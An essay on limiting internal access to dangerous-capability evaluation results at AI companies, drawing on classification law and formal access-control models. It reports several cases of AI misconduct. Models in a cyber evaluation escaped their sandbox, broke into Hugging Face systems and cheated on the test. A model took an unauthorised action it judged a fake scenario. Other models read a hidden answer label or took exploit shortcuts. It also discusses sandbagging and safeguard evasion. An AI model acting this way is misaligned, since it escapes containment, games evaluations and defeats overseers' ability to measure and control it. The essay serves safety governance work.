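# Need-to-know limits on dangerous-capability evaluation results inside AI companies

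## Dangerous-capability evaluations and the teams that use them

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help cause severe harm, such as guiding a person through making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer system. The leading AI companies run these tests before they release a model, and often during training, and use the findings to decide what protections the model needs. Some findings are dangerous to spread, so a company must also decide which employees may see them. Governments have long handled such secrets with the need-to-know rule, under which even a highly trusted person receives a piece of information only when an authorised task requires it. How well the rule would suit an AI company depends heavily on who works with evaluation results and what they do with them.

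### What the tests measure

Most AI benchmarks measure how well a model performs a task. A dangerous-capability evaluation also aims to estimate how much closer the model brings a particular person or group to a particular harm. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, calls a capability dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". Musheno pictures the pathway as a ladder on which everyone starts with some rungs in place, such as money, training or a laboratory. AI adds a few more, and the rungs still missing determine whether the person can cause the harm. The same model therefore helps a novice and a state weapons programme in very different ways.

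In biology, knowing what to do is only part of the work. CSIS cites one study in which non-experts with a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people with only the internet. It also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants, in which models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether people completed a multi-stage task.

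The Virology Capabilities Test is a biology evaluation made up of multiple-choice questions, some with images. Experts who took it averaged 0.221 out of 1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model released in September 2026, reports a score of 0.58. (A system card is the document a company publishes with a new model, covering its test results and the company's reasoning about risk.) A multiple-choice test cannot establish whether a novice would succeed in the lab, so Anthropic also had specialists plan catastrophic scenarios with the model's help and rate that help from 0 to 4. The biology specialists gave a median of 2, the level at which a model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry specialists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. The model got quantities wrong by orders of magnitude and presented guesses as actual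 yields and doses. People who knew how to challenge it caught such errors more often than those who did not.

Cyber evaluations come closer to a real attack. In one, Anthropic gives a model 50 categories of crash that an earlier Claude model found in Firefox 147, all of which Mozilla fixed in version 148. The model has to turn a crash into an exploit (working code that takes control through the flaw) and use it to copy a secret into another directory. It gets five attempts at each category, 250 in all. Mythos 5.1 produced 245 full exploits, compared with 221 for its predecessor, Mythos 5, and 131 for Claude Opus 5. The test leaves out the browser's process sandbox and some other defences, so a success falls short of an attack on a real user's machine.

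### What a threshold triggers

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a company's policy calls for stronger protections. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contain similar pairs of thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic calls its pair CB-1 and CB-2.

| Threshold | Ability of the model | What the company plans to do |
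| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, High | Meaningful help to a person with a basic technical background in creating a known threat | Put safeguards against misuse in place before external release, and security controls during development |
| OpenAI, Critical | Enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole engineering cycle without human intervention | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security |
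| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds in making and deploying weapons with catastrophic potential | Run filters on the model, control who gets exemptions, pay outsiders to find weaknesses, guard against theft |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Replacing the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need for a new weapon | Apply protections at least as strong to a wider set of uses, and share policy recommendations with policymakers |

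No single score settles whether a model has crossed one of these lines. OpenAI weighs its test results alongside everything else it knows, including how sound the tests were. Anthropic writes in the summary of its system card that Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities, but in the detailed section it writes that full confidence is difficult and that it has treated earlier, weaker models as having those capabilities as a precaution. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, calls such assessments "a function of vibes". Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2, which followed in November 2026, fell short of CB-2, but asks what higher number would have changed the verdict and doubts that the method would reveal a sudden jump in advance. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the Mythos 5.1 verdict, notes that the verdict depends on human-intensive evaluations,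 which take a lot of effort to repeat.

Because the verdict depends on judgement rather than a fixed score, a colleague can't check it just by looking up a number. They need access to much of the evidence that the judges saw.

### One result on its way through a company

Several teams work on an evaluation result between the first trial and the release. They are divided below by function, though in a given company one group may do two of the jobs. The example is a cyber evaluation like the Firefox test.

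The evaluation team builds the test environment, runs the trials and grades them. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) observe in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting these tests, that many in-house teams and outside evaluators conduct and review evaluations under intense time pressure, which raises the risk of errors and misjudgements. The evaluation team needs the people who train the model to provide the right versions to test and to report anything odd they have noticed.

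A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. Elicitation means drawing out the most a model can do, through prompting, tools or further training. Refusals are the most obvious obstacle, because a model that declines to answer a virology question looks as if it doesn't know the answer. For that reason, Anthropic ran its CB-1 tests partly on a "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1, from which it had removed the training to refuse, though even that version occasionally refused. Telling a model to keep trying can also raise its score. On ExploitBench, a benchmark that awards up to 16 flags for progress towards a full exploit, Mythos 5.1 averaged 11.80 flags when left alone and 12.61 when the test software told it to keep trying each time it gave up early. The choice of version can outweigh both effects. Anthropic offers the same model to the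 public as Claude Fable 5.1, with filters that on most interfaces send flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so anyone who ran the cyber tests on Fable would in practice be measuring Opus 4.8.

OpenAI regards any one round of elicitation, however good, as a lower bound on what the model might do in the world, because prompting methods and tools keep improving. Elicitation specialists need the evaluation team's transcripts of failed attempts, since a score alone doesn't show why an attempt failed. The evaluation team needs a plain account of how hard the specialists tried.

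The safeguards team builds the refusals, filters and account checks that stop people from using the dangerous capabilities that evaluators found. For cyber requests to Fable 5.1, Anthropic uses a two-stage filter. A small detector reads the model's internal activity on all traffic and passes whatever looks related to hacking to a separate AI model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. To train the second stage, staff collected forbidden exchanges, altered them to resemble the jailbreaks (tricks for getting round safeguards) that worried them most, and gave extra weight to long tasks that a model carries out as an agent, because those enable widespread abuse. Such choices are hard to make without knowing in some detail what the model did in testing. The team also has to know everywhere the model runs. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats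 with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's biological-weapon filters did not run on its contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026.

The security team protects the model's weights, the files of numbers that make it up, because a thief who had them could run the model without filters. OpenAI calls for stronger security at its High threshold while a model is still in development. Security staff therefore need to know that a threshold is near well before the final verdict, but they do not obviously need the exploits.

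Security staff also have to contain the test. CSIS describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026, in which models in an internal cyber evaluation exploited an unknown vulnerability and escaped their isolated environment. They then broke into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, and obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. According to one timeline that CSIS cites, models in training had used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits weeks earlier, and OpenAI had patched the immediate holes and carried on. An evaluation team planning a cyber test would have wanted to know about those earlier exploits. Anthropic later tightened its own testing. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that internal cyber evaluations are running again with new measures in place, while some high-risk training environments are still on hold.

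The Hugging Face break-in also made the measurement unreliable, since a model that steals the answers can score higher than its ability warrants. Sandbagging, in which a model hides its ability because it recognises a test, causes the opposite error. The alignment team, which studies whether models behave as their developers intend, looks for both. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic sampled 500 transcripts from the automated CB-1 tests and 300 from the cyber tests and had another AI model rate each one for signs of sandbagging. None scored above 1 out of 10. One transcript, which was gibberish, scored above 2 for general strangeness.

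Anthropic reasonably calls this audit "lightweight", since a model that kept its intentions out of the transcript might well pass. The company therefore also used a method that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. It applied this to transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged, mostly from an early version of the model, and found cases in which the model apparently interpreted a situation as fake and as a chance to do something unauthorised, which it then did. Anthropic did not regard these as signs of significant misalignment. The alignment team needed access to the model itself and to transcripts, including those from biology tests, because a table of scores would have been useless for this work.

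The results then go to the company's decision-makers. At OpenAI, staff compile them into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across the company. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for deeper research. A second document, the Safeguards Report, describes the ways harm could occur, the safeguards against each, how well they work and what risk remains. The group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee provides oversight. These leaders work mostly from summaries and rely on the teams below them to have debated the details.

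A decision can also go further than the verdict requires. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2 but still restricted its use for sensitive biology research. The public then sees the system card and, from time to time, a Risk Report, a longer document in which Anthropic sets out the risks of all its models together and the evidence for its conclusions.

### Why access to results matters more in 2026

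Evaluation results are sensitive because the record of a test can contain harmful material, such as a working exploit or a corrected laboratory plan. Even a description of the test may show an attacker how a model could be useful to them. McCaslin and colleagues treat such details as information hazards, which are risks that arise from the spread of true information. They advise companies to leave these details out of public reports and give them to an independent third party instead.

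Until recently, dangerous-capability evaluations produced fewer results that companies had reason to keep secret. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its most advanced models, even without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology and cybersecurity. The next month, Anthropic turned on stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, because its tests could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic science training develop biological weapons. In June 2026, Anthropic warned in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* that people could use the model's cyber abilities to cause serious damage if it had no safeguards. Three months later, one series of Firefox trials produced 245 working exploits, though for flaws that Mozilla had already fixed.

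More people can also get direct access to these abilities. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply through recently expanded programmes for the less restricted version of the company's newest model. Evaluation results are therefore one of several ways a dangerous ability might spread, and the safeguards, security and alignment teams also use them in their work. Whether a company should restrict the results depends on whether doing so slows misuse and whether it blocks the review that catches mistakes.

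## How the need-to-know rule works and what it predicts

The US government's published rules for handling secrets show in detail how it applies need-to-know. The main text is Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009. It governs information that officials mark Confidential, Secret or Top Secret because releasing it could damage national security. The order does not cover an AI company's own test results, but a company that wants to control who sees them faces many of the same design choices and probably some of the same side effects.

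### Three conditions for access

Section 4.1 of the order sets three conditions for access. An agency must have found the person eligible, a finding people usually call a clearance. The person must have signed an approved nondisclosure agreement and must need to know the information in question.

Section 6.1 defines need-to-know as a determination that someone requires "specific classified information" to perform, or help perform, a lawful and authorised government function. The word "specific" makes this test stricter than the "need for access" test in an older order, *Executive Order 12968* (1995), which is met when an employee's job requires access to secrets up to a particular level. Meeting the older test justifies a clearance but doesn't determine which files the employee may read.

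The 1995 order also leaves the need-to-know decision to any "authorized holder", meaning someone who already has the information legitimately. Before sharing it, holders must check the other person's clearance, confirm the need and challenge any request that doesn't look well founded. The 2009 definition is vaguer about who decides, referring only to a determination "within the executive branch" under the government's directives.

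Executive Order 13526 is still in force. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises classification across the US government, issued new appeal procedures under the order in August 2026. ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) cites the order as the source of the current rules. The 1995 order also seems to be in force, since no later order appears to have revoked it.

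Both orders have goals besides secrecy. Under section 4.2 of the 2009 order, agencies must make classified information accessible "to the maximum extent possible" to people who meet the three conditions. In an emergency that threatens lives, an agency head can authorise disclosure to someone who does not meet them. Agencies can also waive need-to-know for historians, former presidents and former senior officials. But the duty to share covers only people who already meet the conditions, so it does not help an employee whose need the holder doubts.

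### Compartments and special access programmes

Agencies put their most sensitive secrets in compartments, so that access does not depend on each holder's judgement alone. A compartment is open only to people the agency has individually admitted, or "read in". A codeword on a document identifies its compartment.

*Boundaries* (Anderson, 2020), a textbook chapter on limiting the flow of information between groups, describes the Second World War codeword Ultra, which covered British and American decrypts of messages that Germany had enciphered with the Enigma machine. Besides the cryptologists, translators and analysts, only Allied leaders and their senior generals had access. Winston Churchill had a key to the dispatch box that held his summaries, but his staff did not. Nobody who had ever held an Ultra clearance was allowed to go anywhere they risked capture.

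The modern order provides for special access programmes, which protect information more strictly than is normal for its classification level. Only a few senior officials can create one unless the president authorises someone else. Unless a statute requires the programme, they must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal access criteria are not enough. They must keep the number of programmes to "an absolute minimum" and the number of people in each one reasonably small, and the agency must review every programme annually. For an especially sensitive programme, the agency head can restrict oversight access to ISOO's director alone.

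That last provision matters for anyone adopting this approach, because a programme can have an official reviewer and still have almost no one who can carry out the review.

### Where the practice came from

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project to build the first atomic bombs, insisted on need-to-know, and popular histories tend to credit him with it. Under the project's two basic rules, according to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, a person had to need information for their job and could have only as much of it as the job required. The Nuclear Museum adds that workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors. Scientists rebelled, and Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, insisted on weekly colloquia as an exception.

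But Quist shows that civilian scientists had adopted the principle first. In 1940, the NDRC, a body of leading researchers, was trying to persuade the armed services to share their weapons problems. The researchers had a reputation for publishing everything, so the NDRC required oaths and secrecy pledges and gave each person only the classified information their task required. Its secretary later judged that such strict limits had been unnecessary, though they had probably made the services more willing to share secrets. So the rule at first served partly to show outsiders that the organisation could keep a secret, and an AI company might have the same motive.

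Fission researchers had also begun to withhold papers voluntarily. One unpublished measurement indicated that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists got similar measurements wrong, rejected graphite, and spent the rest of the war trying to obtain enough heavy water instead. The secrecy succeeded because it left an opponent's error uncorrected. A company that withholds a result from its own staff risks leaving a colleague's error uncorrected too.

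Other secret organisations have placed fewer limits on internal sharing. Britain's wartime codebreakers at Bletchley Park worked in compartments, but their successor, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, had far fewer. The blogger siginthistorian (2022) writes that post-war GCHQ vetted its staff and then removed artificial barriers to sharing among them, while access to its reports outside the agency could remain tightly compartmented. Staff still couldn't see everything, but the main restrictions were now between the agency and outsiders. AI companies could also take this approach.

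### The rule as mathematics

*An Overview of Computer Security* (Bishop, 2004) notes that the first formal work on computer security grew out of the military's attempt to enforce need-to-know. By the early 1970s, many users were sharing one machine. The machine had no way to evaluate a user's reasons for wanting a file, so access had to depend on a rule it could check.

Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, supplied one. Give each reader a clearance level L and a set of need-to-know categories C. Give each record a level L′ and a set of categories C′. The reader may read the record only if

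L ≥ L′ and C ⊇ C′.

The first condition requires the reader's level to be at least as high as the record's. The second requires the reader's set to contain every category on the record. Both must hold, so exceeding one condition can't make up for failing the other.

Suppose an AI company has three levels, with 3 the highest, and three categories: bio, cyber and safeguards. One of its most senior engineers has level 3 and the categories {cyber, safeguards}. She builds filters against hacking requests and wants to read a transcript of a model getting past the company's biology filter, in case the same trick works on hers. The transcript has level 2 and the categories {bio, safeguards}.

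| Record | Level | Categories | Can the engineer read it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summary of how often the filters fail | 1 | {safeguards} | Yes |
| Transcript of a successful software exploit | 3 | {cyber} | Yes |
| Transcript of a biology filter failure | 2 | {bio, safeguards} | No, she lacks bio |
| Comparison of biology and cyber filter failures | 3 | {bio, cyber, safeguards} | No, she lacks bio |

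She has the highest level, which is more than the biology transcript requires, but she fails the category test, so a promotion wouldn't help. Three categories make eight possible sets, counting the empty one, and her two categories give her access to records in four of them. In general, each category that a reader lacks halves the number of sets they can access.

The last row shows what happens when someone combines records. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) describes the general structure, in which any two labels have a lowest label that covers both. That label has the higher of the two levels and every category in either set. (An ordered structure like this is called a lattice if any two labels also have a highest label below both.) In Denning's example, a system holds medical, financial and criminal records. A file that combines medical and financial information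 may go only to a place whose label includes both categories.

In the AI company, the comparison is assigned all three categories, so the engineer can't read it. A level 3 colleague who belongs to {bio, safeguards} can't read it either, even though the two of them together could read everything that went into it. The comparison therefore has the fewest eligible readers, although it is the most useful document for cross-team review.

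The rule must also control writing. Otherwise, someone could read a biology transcript and paste it into a file without the bio category. Anderson explains in an earlier edition of *Security Engineering* that Bell and LaPadula's best-known innovation was to stop programs from writing information to a lower level. In some systems, a program accumulates the labels of everything it reads. If it opens a "Secret Crypto" file and then a "Top Secret Daffodil" one, everything it creates afterwards is labeled at least "Top Secret Crypto Daffodil".

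Some information escapes without anyone copying it. Denning considers a program that sets b to zero only if a is zero. If b started at some other value, a person who looks at b afterwards learns whether a was zero, even when the program left b alone. Decisions based on secret results can reveal those results in the same way. If a company switches on a stronger biology filter only when a model crosses a threshold, staff who notice the filter can infer that the model crossed it without reading the report. The Allies faced this problem with Ultra. Before attacking a convoy they knew about from decrypts, they sent a plane to "spot" it, so that the enemy would have another explanation for the attack.

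Bell and LaPadula proved that a system which starts out secure stays secure if every new grant of access meets both conditions and all the labels stay fixed. The proof is by induction. The list of who has access to which record starts with only permitted pairs of reader and record, and each step adds only permitted pairs. They extended the proof to cover changes that loosen restrictions, such as giving a reader another category or removing one from a record. They suspected that tightening restrictions would cause severe difficulties in a working system. For example, if a company removes the bio category from an employee who still has a biology transcript open, the system is immediately in breach.

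Two limits of the model matter more here than the proof. Bell and LaPadula acknowledged that a set of rules could stop users from ever accessing anything and still count as secure, because their definition treats only wrongful access as a failure, not wrongful refusal. The model also bases access on standing membership of a category instead of a judgement about a specific document. Someone in the bio category can open every biology record up to their level, whether or not their current task requires it. In this respect, the model is more permissive than the executive orders, under which a holder must still decide whether the reader needs that particular file.

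### Rules that resemble need-to-know

Least privilege means that a program or account should have only the powers its current task requires, including powers to change, copy or delete. In Anderson's example, a program belonging to a user with a Top Secret clearance starts with no clearance and gains one only when it opens something sensitive. Need-to-know limits what a person learns. A company could satisfy both rules by letting an automated grader read biology transcripts while the employee who runs it sees only the scores. Satisfying one rule does not always satisfy the other, however. Edward Snowden, the contractor who took files from the US National Security Agency in 2013, was a system administrator and could get around the access controls on many compartments. He needed broad powers to keep the machines running, but he did not need to know what the files contained.

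Trade secrecy protects information because competitors would profit from it. Bishop points out that firms apply need-to-know to their proprietary designs too, so the two often overlap. But a firm can share a trade secret with its entire staff, provided nobody tells a rival. A leaked trade secret also harms mainly the firm, while a leaked laboratory protocol could harm people with no connection to it. An AI company has both reasons for secrecy, and outsiders may find it hard to tell which one explains a particular restriction. Training methods that improve a model's test score, for example, are commercially valuable whether or not they affect safety.

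Under originator control, whoever produced the information decides whether recipients may pass it on. The 2009 order makes this the exception for new documents. An agency that receives classified information can generally share it with another agency whose staff meet the three conditions, unless the originating agency has marked it as requiring permission. For documents older than the order, the originator must consent by default. In an AI company, a safeguards team that receives a biology transcript under need-to-know alone can decide whether the alignment team needs a copy. Under originator control, the evaluation team that produced the transcript could refuse to let it be shared, even though it might expose a mistake in the evaluation team's work.

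### Five predictions

The orders and the model describe how access should work. One can predict how people in an AI company would behave under the rule from the incentives it creates.

First, cutting the number of readers should reduce leaks, but only from people who lose access. Fewer people can then sell a result, mention it carelessly or have their accounts hacked. The risk should fall roughly in proportion to the number of readers if all are equally likely to leak, but they aren't, and the people who work most closely with the dangerous material all keep their access. Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who betrayed almost the entire US agent network in Russia, had built up access to many compartments, which Anderson attributes to his long service, seniority and job in counterintelligence. Much of that access probably looked justified under the need-to-know rule at the time. An AI company should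 expect the rule to mainly prevent leaks by casual readers and do little to stop a malicious member of the biology team.

Second, holders will refuse too often. A holder who shares a result that later leaks is clearly partly to blame, but if a refusal causes a colleague to miss an error, nobody may ever connect the two. The 2009 order has the same imbalance. It lists sanctions for disclosing secrets to unauthorised people, even through negligence, and for classifying information improperly. It has no specific sanction for refusing a colleague who needed the information, though a general clause covers breaches of the order's other provisions.

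To see how strong the effect could be, let q be the chance that sharing a result causes a leak, H the harm from a leak and B the benefit of sharing. The company gains from sharing whenever B is greater than qH. The holder, however, compares the credit they would get, r, with the blame they can expect, qD, where D is the penalty for a leak. Suppose q is 1 in 1,000, H is 1,000 and B is 20. Sharing then brings the company a benefit of 20 against an expected harm of 1, but a holder who would get no credit and expects any blame at all does better by refusing.

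This prediction should hold less well where the holder of the results wants something from the reader. An evaluation team that needs an elicitation specialist to explain a low score has good reason to hand over the transcripts. Refusals should be more common when the requester might criticise the work, or when approval lies with a security office that has no use for the answer. Anderson complains that a typical corporate security policy never addresses who determines need-to-know and how. On this reasoning, that omission would greatly affect how often staff get what they need.

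Third, the company will lose uses of information that nobody foresaw. For a request to succeed, someone must connect a piece of information with a task, and there may be nobody who knows about both. For example, biology testers might discover that a fault in the software that runs their trials makes a model give up early and score too low. The cyber team uses the same software, but the testers put the file in the bio category because they found the fault during a biology trial. The cyber team can't request the file because it doesn't know the file exists.

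These losses are hard to measure because no request is refused when they occur, so a company that grants every request can still have them. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, leaders of the US intelligence agencies claimed that compartments had hindered them and that better sharing might have prevented the attacks. They were judging in hindsight and also wanted more data, so their claim is weak evidence of how often such losses occur.

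Fourth, compartments will multiply and remain after the reasons for them are gone. N codewords allow 2^N combinations, so 20 codewords allow 1,048,576. Anderson reports that some intelligence agencies have had more than a million compartments active. People also create new combinations in ordinary work, whenever they write a document that draws on two existing ones.

Incentives add to the growth, because creating a compartment protects its owner immediately, while closing one makes whoever closes it responsible for anything that gets out afterwards. The formal model allows compartments to be closed, since Bell and LaPadula proved that removing a category from a record is safe in their sense. The drafters of the US rules evidently expected secrets to linger, because they required annual reviews of special access programmes and set a general deadline of 25 years for declassifying historically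 valuable records, with exceptions that can run to 50 or 75. The Federation of American Scientists singled out another provision for praise: "No information may remain classified indefinitely."

Deadlines have not solved the problem. The government's appeals panel for declassification had more than 1,200 cases waiting in August 2026, and ISOO attributes more than half to agencies that missed their own time limits for replying. These are disputes about releasing documents, mostly to the public, so they don't measure how many internal compartments are out of date, but they do show how easily an agency can keep something secret by failing to decide. In an AI company, 25 years would be far too long, because a restriction might lose its purpose within months, once the vendor has fixed a flaw or a more capable model is on public sale.

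The growth is not inevitable, at least after a large enough shock. President Bush ordered more sharing after the 2001 attacks, and the agencies built tools to search across systems that had once been heavily compartmented. Anderson notes that with the labels gone, it is unclear how an agency would stop another spy like Ames.

Fifth, staff will work around the compartments. They have deadlines, and much of their work requires combining information that the rule keeps apart. Anderson found that software built on the lattice model isolated data well but gave intelligence analysts little of the help they needed to combine material from different compartments and produce cleaned-up versions for wider use. When the approved way to share information is slow, an AI researcher can describe a transcript over lunch, leave the sensitive category off a summary, or ask a manager to give the whole team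 access just in case.

Sometimes the organisation itself gives up on compartments. The US Navy tried to divide its ships into compartments with different cipher keys, but it might send any ship anywhere without notice, and a ship without the local keys could not operate. All 800 ships ended up with the same set, which the Walker spy family sold to the Soviet Union. At the CIA, an internal report on the 2017 leak of its hacking tools found that users shared system administrators' passwords and that most of the sensitive cyberweapons were not compartmented. Users may have shared passwords out of carelessness rather than to get round restrictions, so the Navy's experience is better evidence for this prediction.

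Over-refusal and workarounds can easily occur together. Someone who holds the results might cautiously refuse a stranger's written request, then tell a friend the same thing in conversation. Access then depends on whom an employee knows, which is a poor guide to whether they could spot a mistake. The official list of readers also omits people who learned the results informally, so a company that relies on it will overestimate how much the rule has reduced the risk of a leak. To check the list, the company would have to compare it with what people in other teams know.

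## What a result contains and which parts could help an attacker

An evaluation result contains very different kinds of information, but a compartment applies the same access rule to everything inside it. A cyber test, for example, can produce both a one-line verdict and a working exploit. If the company puts them in the same compartment, the verdict becomes as hard to get as the exploit. The table splits a result into eight parts, with rough judgements of how long each stays dangerous.

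| Part | What an attacker gains | How long the danger lasts | Who needs it for review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verdict on a threshold | Which model is worth stealing or jailbreaking, and for what | Mostly until the company publishes it | Every safety team, and the decision-makers |
| Scores | Which model to choose for a particular task | Until publication, or until a stronger model is on sale | Elicitation, alignment and safeguards teams |
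| Test questions and answers | Usually little, though some answers supply missing know-how | Years in biology, often months in cyber | Elicitation specialists, and subject experts outside the evaluation team |
| Elicitation method | A recipe for getting the same ability out of this model or a weaker one | Until models do as well without it | Elicitation and alignment teams |
| Transcripts | Worked attempts, including the dead ends to avoid | As long as the most dangerous thing in them | Alignment, elicitation and safeguards teams |
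| Threat pathway | A shortlist of promising routes and the steps that block them | Years | Safeguards team and outside experts |
| Known gaps in safeguards | A way past the filters on a model already in use | Until the company fixes the gap | Safeguards and security teams |
| Harmful output or discoveries | A working exploit or a corrected laboratory plan | For an exploit, until users install the fix; for a laboratory plan, perhaps indefinitely | The software's maintainers, and the few specialists who can check whether it works |

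### What a score leaves out

Scores are among the safer parts to share, but a reviewer can do little with them alone. One of the biology tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has 60 multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, the kind of know-how that scientists pick up at the bench. Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 63.33%, below the 80% that the company treats as a warning line. But the model had refused many questions or answered them only in part. When OpenAI counted all of those as correct to get a cautious upper bound, the score rose by 16 questions to 90%, which is above the warning line.

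The answer format can change how models compare. On the Virology Capabilities Test, OpenAI's older models o1 and o3 both scored 59% when they had to pick a single correct answer. When SecureBio, the nonprofit behind the test, later made them identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) suggest in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that the easier format had hidden a real improvement. An attacker gains almost nothing from knowing the format, so a company can share it freely.

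Other errors show up only in transcripts. In a test OpenAI used to run, a model had to pick out which of five candidate proteins would really bind to a target, without being told how many would. Staff who analysed the transcripts found that some interim versions of the model had inferred the number from a label in the test software that included the phrase "single_true". In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was assigned, recalled a different known flaw and used that to take control. ExploitBench gives full credit for taking control, so the score looks like a clean success. A transcript that reveals this kind of shortcut also records the attack.

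The same conflict is sharper for harmful output, because a colleague who wants to know whether the output would work needs the text that the company has most reason to guard. SecureBio gave a helpful-only version of Astra a test called Advanced Screening Evasion, and the model produced the first response SecureBio had seen that earned full credit on both of the test's criteria. SecureBio's experts still had concerns about the response's efficiency and reliability, so nobody knows whether it would work in practice. OpenAI published the score and the experts' concerns but not the response.

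### Can a bare verdict be dangerous?

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) distinguishes several ways true information can do harm, three of which apply here. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that raises the risk even without the details, because a capable developer can work them out. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to an especially potent possibility, even one that is already known.

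A working exploit is a data hazard. A clever elicitation trick or a threat pathway may be an idea hazard. A verdict contains no instructions, so any danger it poses comes mainly from the attention it draws. Bostrom argues that there are countless ways to do harm, and an adversary has to search for the few worth the effort. Defenders study their own worst weaknesses, so their conclusions can save the adversary much of that work.

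According to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018), Japan developed biological weapons because it took Western powers' public renunciation of them in the Geneva protocols as a sign that they were useful. The paper also says that, decades later, American worry about bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to start a bioweapons programme. Press coverage can have a similar effect. When scientists published a method for assembling horsepox virus from synthetic DNA, journalists spelled out what else it made possible. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (Esvelt, 2018) blames that coverage for efficiently spreading the dangerous information.

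These cases support a general worry about drawing attention to a danger, but they are weak grounds for hiding a threshold verdict from a company's own staff. The signals that reached Japan and Al-Qaeda were public, and they pointed to a whole class of weapon that the recipients had not seriously pursued. A verdict in 2026 tells people much less that is new. SecureBio's public dashboard, which has all its scores for models from nine companies over more than three years, already shows frontier models ahead of human experts.

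Withholding a verdict can also reveal it. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable. A company that normally announces when a model stays below a threshold will struggle to hide that the next one has crossed it.

The attention argument is stronger when the potential attackers have little skill. Lewis and colleagues note that a few sophisticated adversaries will probably find the easy insights themselves, so defenders lose little by sharing them. Sharing is riskier when there are many unsophisticated adversaries, since many of them would never have found those insights alone. The argument also gets stronger as the information gets more specific. Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle in which the hardest piece to discover is the most hazardous one to reveal. The statement "This model reached the biology threshold"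 reveals no piece of the puzzle. A full threat pathway lists the steps that stop most people and marks the one that the model now solves, so an attacker who read it would know where to use the model first.

Unlike a software flaw, which becomes less dangerous once it is patched, a biological method can become more dangerous as the equipment it needs gets cheaper. If restrictions on biological results expire on a fixed date, the information could be more dangerous when it is released than when the company first restricted it.

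Data hazards are the clearest case for restriction, but even there secrecy can make mistakes harder to find. In 2013, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence, and the journal agreed because no treatment existed. This left few groups able to work on a treatment and made the original claim harder to check. When other laboratories later received the bacterium, their results contradicted the original findings about both the sequence and the antitoxins.

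### The Astra announcement

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). By 17:36 UTC, Constantin (2026) had reported in The Next Web article *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that the company was pausing some work on the model.

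A model reaches OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working exploits for them without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target, given only a high-level goal. A verdict of "cannot rule out" is weaker than a finding that Astra could do either. OpenAI confirmed the verdict in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September and published the system card two days later.

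| Part | Public on 7 August | Public by 3 September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verdict | OpenAI cannot rule out Critical | Astra is Critical |
| Scores | None | Yes, including 100% on ExploitBench |
| Test questions | None | Descriptions of the tests |
| Elicitation method | None | An outline, such as the tools and number of attempts the model had |
| Transcripts | None | Short excerpts and descriptions |
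| Threat pathway | The definition of the threshold | Two broad routes to harm: malicious users, and the model acting without permission |
| Gaps in safeguards | Some internal work did not yet meet the new security requirements | How often safeguards failed in tests, without the prompts that beat them |
| Harmful discoveries | None | Two unknown flaws and several exploit chains, without working details |

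If OpenAI had limited the verdict to a handful of staff on the night it decided, the limit would have lasted less than a day. A limit on the scores could have lasted 25 days, and a limit on the exploits would make sense until the software's users had installed fixes. Other staff could also have guessed the verdict when OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that fell short of its new controls.

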